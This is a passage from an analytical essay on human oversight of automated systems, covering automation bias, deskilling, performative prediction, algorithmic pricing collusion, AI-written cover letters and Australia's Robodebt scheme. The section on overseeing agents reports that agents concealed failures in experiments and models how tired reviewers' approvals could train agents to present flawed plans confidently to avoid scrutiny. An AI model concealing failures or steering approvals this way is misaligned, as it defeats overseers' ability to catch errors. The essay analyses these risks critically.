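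Training doctors to use AI critically doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. They were free to ignore the advice and had no waiting patients to hurry them.

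Both experiments used far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real system, which could make the results look too good or too bad. Doctors might be more suspicious when they see a wrong suggestion every few minutes than when they see one a month and may have stopped looking for it. The experiments also don't show whether doctors are better off with AI overall, since a system that is usually right can prevent more mistakes than it causes.

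### Developers who review agents

Software developers have to check long sequences of actions, while a radiologist checks one suggestion at a time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research which found that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They grow distant from the code they are supposed to review, and then find even simple problems hard to fix. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers admitted that they often approved some kinds of action without looking closely.

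Relying on tests is a sensible shortcut because they run on every version of the code and fatigue doesn't affect them. But they check only what somebody thought to check, and if the agent wrote them, they may reflect its misunderstanding of the task. A developer who reads the plan and sees that the tests pass has examined what the agent meant to do and part of the result, but could still miss that the agent deleted a file along the way.

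These studies describe how developers review, but they don't measure how many mistakes get through. Approval rates don't measure that either. Users of Claude Code approved nearly all of its permission requests before Anthropic automated most of the checks. If users reject 50 requests in 1,000, and one of the 1,000 is dangerous, their approval rate is 95% whether or not they rejected the dangerous one. Measuring how often users catch dangerous requests requires a set of requests already known to be dangerous.

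### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the attention, judgement and knowledge they need to do it, and that training can then make the agents harder to supervise. The evidence for the steps of this argument is uneven:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
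| Agents produce more than people can review, and people tire of approving it | Shown mainly by users' own reports |
| People accept wrong output from AI | Shown in experiments, mostly on single answers or predictions |
| Long use of AI weakens skill and critical thinking | Partly shown, for people who use AI to do a task |
| Supervising agents has the same effect | Inferred from the steps above |
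| Tired users' approvals teach agents to discourage scrutiny | Inferred; Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop |
| Agents learn which failures their supervisors will miss | Inferred from experiments in which agents concealed failures |

The weakest link is between using AI and supervising it. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found less connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model. These people had handed over the writing, but that doesn't show what happens to an editor who spends the day finding faults in other people's essays. Some kinds of supervision might even sharpen judgement. There is also a difference between a reviewer who is tired at four o'clock and one who has become worse at the job. The tired reviewer needs a break, which would do little for the other. (Whether people lose skills over the years is a question of its own.)

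Suppose a developer trains an agent on a user's approvals, and the agent can present a flawed plan either with its doubts spelled out or with a confident summary. An attentive user approves 20% of flawed plans in either form. A tired user approves 40% of those with doubts and 80% of those with confident summaries. Training on the attentive user's approvals favors neither style, but training on the tired user's approvals rewards a flawed plan twice as often when it sounds confident. This happens even if nobody intends it, because the developer counts each approval as a success.

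But the loop works only if approvals like these substantially affect training. Mitchell and colleagues point out that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other models, and take this as a further reason not to count on human feedback to correct the system. This practice also weakens their argument, because a tired user's approvals can't teach an agent much if the developer hardly uses them. The danger would then come from the models that give the feedback, which may have weaknesses of their own.

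They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to read, while an agent asks someone to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. An experiment could test that. A company could plant known mistakes in its agents' work and track the share each reviewer catches over a year. If the share fell among people who reviewed agents' work all day but not among colleagues who also did the work themselves, the result would directly support their claim.

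### What helps, and what it costs

One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read animal X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were no slower and agreed with it less often, but this was true whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer.

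Whether more disagreement improves decisions depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a lender's system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 60% of the wrong decisions and only 1.5% of the right ones corrects 12 and wrongly overturns about 15, so the lender would do better without the review. If 100 of the decisions were wrong, the same reviewer would correct 60 and wrongly overturn about 14. As machines improve, reviewers therefore have to become more selective to help, at least where both kinds of mistake do equal harm.

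Making suggestions less immediate can also reduce over-reliance. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing ingredients, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion or request it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received a suggestion with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses tools by how much staff like them could end up removing these extra steps.

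People can also check fewer cases more carefully. Suppose a system makes 5 mistakes in 100 applications, and an officer has time either to skim all 100 or to read 20 properly. Skimming an application catches 20% of mistakes, and reading it catches 80%. An officer who skims all 100 finds 1 of the 5 mistakes on average. If the system can flag 20 doubtful applications that contain 3 of its mistakes, an officer who reads those finds 2.4 on average. But if the flags are no better than chance, the 20 contain 1 mistake on average, and the officer finds 0.8. The lender has to keep checking a sample of the unflagged applications to know whether the flags are better than chance.

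A large Swedish trial suggests that selective checking can work in medicine. Two radiologists normally read every breast scan in the country's screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a system in which AI rated each scan's risk, and usually only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. Among nearly 106,000 women, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the other, and the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about as common in both. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the scans, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from directing radiologists to the right scans. Still, the result is reassuring because the trial tested the whole loop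 in a working hospital service.

Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures, including breaks, task rotation, and rewards for careful review instead of volume targets. Few of these are supported by evidence from people who supervise AI agents, and some are new. The researchers favour combining several, partly because measures such as compulsory breaks and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement has begun to decline.

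Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether a reviewer is still catching mistakes, but it is slow. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch between 13 and 19 out of 20 about 95% of the time. At one planted error per working day, a manager would need a month to reach 20, and still couldn't confidently tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Pooling results across a team gives an answer sooner. Somebody also has to make sure that no planted error reaches a customer.

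Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Monitoring can also distort the work it measures. If a lender tracks how long its officers spend on each file, they can leave files open while they do something else. If it rewards them for rejecting the machine's decisions, they will reject more of them, including correct ones.

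## Do people lose the skills the loop still needs?

Some people get worse at work that a machine has taken over, but the evidence is stronger for newcomers who never learn a skill than for experts who forget one. When a lender buys a credit score and its loan officers stop estimating risk themselves, experienced officers may slowly get worse at it, and new ones may never learn. A skill can also stop mattering, as telephone operators' speed at the switchboard eventually did.

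A skill that fades, or that newcomers never acquire, damages the loop only if a person still needs it as the fallback, who does the work when the machine fails, or as the checker, who notices when the machine is wrong. If the lender's scoring system breaks down and applicants can wait a day, nobody has to estimate risk by hand. If the system keeps running but produces bad scores, waiting doesn't help, because someone has to recognise that they are bad. (Losing a skill can also make a person's other tasks slower, which is a cost even when the loop still works.)

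### What airline pilots forget

Bainbridge predicted that people who mostly monitor a machine would lose their skill at running the process. Airline pilots are a good group to test because they learned to fly without much of the automation they now use. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The researchers counted only errors that would matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

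The pilots could still fly by hand. While approaching the airport area, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, and almost never left their course. They had more trouble with speed when they had to abandon a landing, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them, only one of the 16 made no serious error. Seven misjudged by at least two nautical miles where to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They still knew how to operate the older radio equipment, but they didn't keep checking the chart and working out what came next. A 1971 study found the same pattern in pilots who hadn't flown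 for four months.

Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots earlier in their careers, so the pilots may have had some of these weaknesses all along. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suspect that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating. But people whose minds wander easily might make more errors regardless of what they had practised. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots for *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* and found that hand-flying without automated guidance also depended on practice and training.

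In another test, Casner and colleagues made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots then resolved the problem fairly quickly, while the others set off the warning 4 to 13 times.

The crew of Air France flight 447 faced a similar failure on 1 June 2009, when ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of their Airbus A330 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, the recorded speeds were wrong for less than a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, then stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. In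 the simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, though they knew they were taking part in an experiment.

The BEA found that the two co-pilots in this accident had never trained at high altitude in either flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed. People often cite the accident as a case of skills fading through disuse, but the co-pilots may never have acquired these skills. The autopilot normally flew that part of the journey, so the gap in their training was unlikely to be noticed until they had to take over.

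### Doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

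This before-and-after design has several weaknesses, most of which the researchers list. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex couldn't remove. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which would be expected if those centres had just had an unusually good three months.

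Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it made doctors worse when they worked without it.

Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience also seem unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marker and looked less carefully without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that helps to separate the two explanations. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again.

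| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

(The Polish figures count adenomas of any size and the Norwegian ones count polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only the changes are comparable.)

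Neither Norwegian group performed significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. A decline that disappears once doctors stop using AI looks more like a habit of relying on it than a forgotten skill.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had also gained about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss. Practice could also have hidden a loss in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed doctors at a Japanese centre for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. Lasting skill loss among experienced doctors therefore looks doubtful.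 But if they look less carefully on days without AI, that still matters for the patients they examine then.

### Learning with the answers at hand

Newcomers have no skill to lose, but they still have to acquire it while a machine does part of the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library they hadn't used before. They had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. This half didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower than the others on a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards. The quiz tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the library's concepts, all skills people need to check an AI's code.

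How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it do the whole job averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. But the AI group had only about 26 people, who fell into six patterns of use, so each average comes from a handful of people. They also chose their own way of working.

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI improved learning in an experiment with 211 American undergraduates, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. The students had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test right afterwards, those who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. The advantage lasted for students who mostly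 asked the AI to explain things, but faded for the few who had it write the essay.

The instructions may explain much of the disagreement. The programmers had to finish quickly, and nobody had asked them to learn the library for its own sake. The students had to learn the topic, and their payment depended on how well they did. Students with AI also spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most workplaces are probably closer to the programmers' situation, since employers usually want the task done quickly.

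The design of the tool matters too. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Access to ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without it, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did no detectable harm to exam scores. In another trial, people who practised responding with empathy and got feedback from an AI improved by almost a standard deviation. Fan thinks the common factor is whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but notes that no trial has randomly assigned people to do more or less of it.

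Studies in which people choose whether to use AI are harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who hadn't, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the elite ICPC and IOI contests. Those contests may select people who use AI to practise more, since anyone who uses it to avoid practice would struggle to qualify.

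These experiments show that people can produce good work with AI and learn little from it, so an employer can't judge a trainee's progress from AI-assisted work alone. But most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks, while a loan officer or a surgeon takes years to train. Nobody has yet followed comparable trainees with and without AI until they became experts.

### When one task teaches another

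Trammell suggests in *Workflows and Automation* that employers combine tasks into jobs partly because practice at one task helps with another. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes his example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing and the programmer is only half as productive at debugging code they didn't write, debugging fills the whole day and the AI saves no time.

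More generally, suppose the automated task took a share *s* of the worker's time, and the worker now does the rest at *p* times the old speed. The time needed, as a share of what it was, is

(1 − *s*)/*p*

With *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, the work takes 62.5% of the original time, so automation saves 37.5% instead of the expected 50%. It saves no time once *p* falls to 1 − *s*.

The programmer could slow down for two reasons. They didn't write this particular program, which is a handicap from the first day. After ten years of not writing any programs, they may also have lost skill, which could slow them down more. Trammell sees Shen and Tamkin's result as support for his idea, and it does suggest that people understand code less well when AI writes it. However, their quiz measured what people knew straight after the task, not how long debugging takes or how skills change over a career.

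At the approval desk, having a machine handle the ordinary applications cut the officers' work from 600 minutes a day to 280, all of it on 20 hard cases. A lender that evaluates the machine after a year will see only this saving of 320 minutes, but much of it could disappear later. Suppose that officers who have never handled ordinary applications need 25 minutes for a hard case instead of 14. Once they have replaced the experienced staff, the hard cases will take 500 minutes a day, and the saving will fall to 100 minutes. If they need 30 minutes for each case, there will be no saving.

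Even a lender that foresees this may not pay to train new officers, who could then leave for a competitor. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which workers learn from the tasks they perform. The same economy can settle into a state with a lot of learning or one with little. Cheaper automation makes people better off in the high-learning state but worse off in the low-learning one.

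Some evidence suggests that fewer newcomers are getting the chance to learn. *Learning by Doing*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cites an analysis of employment since 2022. Job growth for early-career workers in roles exposed to AI lagged 13% behind that of peers in less exposed fields, while employment of experienced workers in the same roles held steady or grew. The article connects this with the economist Enrique Ide's argument that newcomers pick up unwritten knowledge through entry-level tasks, so automating those tasks can stop one generation from passing it on to the next. Fan also cites research that found junior hiring declined at firms that adopted AI.

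These figures don't prove that experts will become scarce. Firms may have cut junior jobs for other reasons, and they may need fewer experts if machines take over the hard cases too. AI can also teach people who are already at work, though perhaps not the ones who most need it. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones.

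### When nobody needs the skill

Once AT&T had replaced its last operators, it had no reason to keep anyone practiced in connecting calls by hand. Technicians could repair a failed exchange, and a room full of operators couldn't have handled the traffic in the meantime. The skill disappeared without harming the telephone network, though it had been the operators' livelihood.

In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about medicine. If AI reliably spots growths, doctors may put less effort into watching every frame and more into inspecting the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is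 absent, faulty or misleading.

The principle seems right, but van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to both calculators and autopilots, which need very different fallbacks. Someone whose calculator breaks can borrow another, while a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft immediately. Colonoscopy is somewhere in between. Most patients could wait for a broken system to be fixed, but the doctor still has to find whatever a working system misses.

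A hospital that always has AI available might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if patients do better overall. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. The result supports using AI, but it doesn't show that doctors could safely stop looking for adenomas themselves.

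### Practice and what it costs

Practice helps only if it exercises the skill at risk. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied, 11 at least sometimes flew without the autopilot but with the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. The researchers think this probably does too little to keep pilots good at reading their instruments. None of the pilots practised navigating with the older radio equipment alone. Seven had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the others when the instruments failed, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

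Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis. They cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills, and these should cost less to use than a full cockpit replica. Pilots could also practise by following the route themselves while the computer flies it, but the researchers doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

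For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled work or simulation with the AI off. They don't estimate how much working without AI would reduce detection, but the Norwegian results give a rough idea. Inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If a hospital switched the AI off one day in five, these doctors would find polyps in about 1.5 fewer patients per 100. Simulated practice would avoid those missed polyps but take up the doctors' time. AI made no clear difference for experienced doctors, so working without it would have little effect on their results. But the trial also found no clear loss of skill for the practice to prevent.

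The letter also recommends that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a hospital needs about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it. A doctor who performs 1,000 a year, a fifth of them without AI, would take four years to do the second 800. The hospital can get an answer sooner by pooling its doctors' results, but then it may not notice if one of them has become much worse.

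## How do people outside the automated step respond?

Borrowers, job applicants and competitors often change their behavior when a machine takes over one step of a loop. The machine then receives data that differ from the data it was built on, even if the machine and the loop's structure stay the same. This differs from the acceptance loop that Kozodoi and colleagues simulated, in which the public did not change but the lender saw a misleading sample of it.

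### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A traffic forecast does this when drivers hear it and take another road. Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the population that appears once people are living with that model, and the quantity to minimise is

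performative risk of θ = average error of model θ on D(θ)

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining the model on the newest data. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best model for the data its use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender in each round. Half have a savings account, and 90% of those repay, compared with 60% of the others. The lender lends to everyone but offers larger loans to people with higher scores. It adds 30 points for having an account, to match the 30-percentage-point gap in repayment. Applicants learn about this, and for every point on offer, 2.5% of the people without an account open one just before applying, which doesn't make them more likely to repay. After each round, the lender resets the points to match the repayment gap in that round.

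| Round | Points for an account | People who open one | Account holders who repay | Others who repay | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 375 | 77.1% | 60% | 17.1 |
| 2 | 17.1 | 214 | 81.0% | 60% | 21.0 |
| 3 | 21.0 | 263 | 79.7% | 60% | 19.7 |
| Stable point | 20 | 250 | 80% | 60% | 20 |

At the stable point, the score is right on average for both groups, and a lender that checked its predictions would be satisfied. But 250 people have opened accounts that serve no purpose, the original savers appear riskier than they are, and having an account is now a weaker predictor of repayment.

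The lender could also do better than the stable point. Its squared error would be lowest if it gave only about 13 points, because fewer people would bother to open an account and having one would be more informative. But the lender would have to resist retraining, because the data would show a gap of about 23 points, which would seem to justify a bigger reward. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models generally differ, although under some conditions they are close.

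Retraining may also never settle. Suppose instead that 80% of the people without an account open one if it is worth at least 20 points, and nobody does otherwise. The lender offers 30 points, sees the gap shrink to 16.7 and cuts the reward. Nobody opens an account in the next round, the gap returns to 30, and the cycle starts again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitably well-behaved measures of error, retraining converges if

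ε < γ/β

Here ε is how far the data move for a given change in the model, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast its slope can change. The condition resembles the one for a stable feedback loop, with people's sensitivity to the score as part of the gain. "Performative Prediction" also simulates the lending case, using real credit records and invented reactions. The simulated applicants could alter features such as the number of open credit lines, but not their age, and the alterations did not affect whether they defaulted.

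In the savings example, only the loop's behaviour over time changes. The arrows in the lender's diagram and everyone's jobs stay the same.

### Sellers that watch each other

A seller's competitors can also react, and their reaction may be automatic too. A firm that sets prices runs a loop in which it observes its rivals' prices, chooses its own and then observes its profit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs choose the prices in a simulated market with two firms and 15 possible prices.

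The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table that estimates, for every situation, how much each price will earn in the long run. The situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time. After each round, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience displaces old, and δ sets how much weight the program gives future profit. At first the programs pick prices at random, and they gradually come to rely on the table. They can't communicate, and nobody tells them to cooperate.

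Calvano and colleagues measured average profits on a scale where 0% is ordinary competition and 100% is what the firms would earn by acting as a single monopolist. The programs ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how they learned. They kept prices high by punishing cuts: if one firm lowered its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both firms' prices gradually rose again. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so couldn't punish cuts, profits were close to competitive. Programs that gave little weight to future profits also earned far less. This is good evidence that the high prices came from a learned strategy, because if the programs had just failed to find the best price, there would be no reason for profits to fall when they couldn't retaliate.

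The market was much simpler than a real one, and the learning was slow. With mid-range settings, behaviour took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 19 months at one price change a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. Pricing agents built on large language models have since reached high prices quickly in similar experiments, so slow learning is less of an obstacle than it was.

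Real petrol stations seem to behave similarly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing patterns that suggest a station had started using it. Because stations that adopt the software might also differ from the rest in other ways, they used adoption by a station's headquarters, which affects whether the station gets the software but is less likely to reflect conditions on its own street.

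Stations without a local competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose 28% in two-station markets where both stations had the software, and did not change where only one did. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the economists, gives a rise of 30% for markets with two or three stations.

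If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained too. This suggests that margins rose because of how the programs respond to each other, but it doesn't prove that they learned to punish price cuts, as the simulated ones did. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists, also discuss how firms that adopt the same software could collude through its supplier, which would also raise the prices motorists pay.

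Station managers could watch the price across the street long before 2017, so competitors were already connected. Automation changed how the loop behaved over time. A trial at one station would not have shown this, just as tests with only two cars understated the effect of adaptive cruise control in a line of cars.

### Letters that anyone can write

In hiring, applicants have used automation to write their cover letters, and employers, who are outside that step, have to respond. Employers used to treat the effort of tailoring a letter to the job as a sign of ability or interest.

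*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with a price and a brief proposal. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once language models were in wide use, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

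*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some paying members a button that writes their letters. The data cover 5.8 million bids for work in web programming and internet marketing. Members who had written generic letters improved the most, so letters became more alike. Members sent over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button.

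| How strongly each feature predicted a callback | Change after the button arrived |
|---|---|
| Tailoring, all letters | −52% |
| Tailoring, letters written with the button | −70% |
| Tailoring, letters written without it | −36% |
| The worker's reputation score on the platform | +22% |

Applicants who never used the cover-letter button also lost much of the benefit of a careful letter, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than new employers did. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, so the button may not be the only cause of these changes.

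The loop's connections changed because the letter now had less influence on the decision and work history had more, but the employer still read applications and chose among them.

The two studies differ on how much harm this did. Galdin and Silbert used data from before language models to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Cui and colleagues studied the months after the button was introduced and found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many workers completed, or what workers were paid.

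Some of the difference arises because the simulation takes letters away and gives employers nothing new in return, whereas real employers could turn to work histories. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so histories may be a poor substitute for letters. Stable totals are also weak evidence that the market coped, because an employer who hires the wrong person has still filled the job. Even in the simulation, the share of jobs filled fell by just 1.5%. The steady completion rate is better evidence, but it comes from 2023 and from a platform where most bidders have a visible record, which a school-leaver applying for a first job lacks.

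Applicants may respond by spending even more on their applications. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows how this can happen when AI helps weak applicants more than strong ones. Suppose an applicant gains $100 by passing for strong, and each unit of polish costs a weak applicant $10 and a strong one $5. A strong applicant can stand out by spending $50 on ten units, because a weak applicant would have to spend the whole $100 to match them. If AI lowers the costs to $4 and $3, the strong applicant needs 25 units to deter the weak one and spends $75, while employers learn exactly what they did before.

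Vaccari's model also includes evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. With enough of this evidence, employers can identify strong applicants without applicants competing on how polished their applications are. But a modest increase in such testing can backfire if it leads the AI company to redesign or reprice its product for weaker applicants.

### Work passed to the citizen

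The Australian government's Robodebt scheme automated a comparison of income records and left the people it affected to do much of what its staff used to do. The welfare department had for years checked what benefit recipients declared against tax records. According to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff used to treat a mismatch as only the start of a review, and they took up about 20,000 of the most serious cases each year. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details of what it had paid and when.

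Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients and told them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't answer, or couldn't document another figure, the system spread the total income their employer reported evenly over the period and calculated a debt, even though the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight.

Suppose someone is out of work for 13 fortnights, receives a $500 benefit in each, and then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the rest of the year. They earn $26,000 that year, or $1,000 a fortnight averaged over all 26 fortnights. If the benefit cuts out at that income, the system calculates that the person was never entitled to it and issues a debt of $6,500, although the person owes nothing. The inquiry's expert adds, in an account published by Austaxpolicy, that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't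 coincide.

An Australian Senate committee wrote in Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the system "outsources the clarification stage" to the recipient. By Baum and Laux's test, officers had been in the loop, since no debt could arise without them. Recipients were now on the loop, because the debt went ahead unless they stopped it. Many didn't know it was coming. Letters went to addresses years out of date. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Others logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, with no warning that the system would then average it.

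The roles changed most, but the connections also changed, because the employer's answer was no longer used in the decision unless the recipient obtained it. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

The department had moved from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. If each letter took its recipient two hours, the recipients together did as much work as 1,000 full-time staff, and none of it appeared in the department's costs. Some of the work still fell to the department. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how it had to hire short-term employees, who lacked the necessary expertise, to deal with the inquiries. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at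 $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report* records that in May 2020 the government announced it would refund what people had repaid on debts based on averaging.

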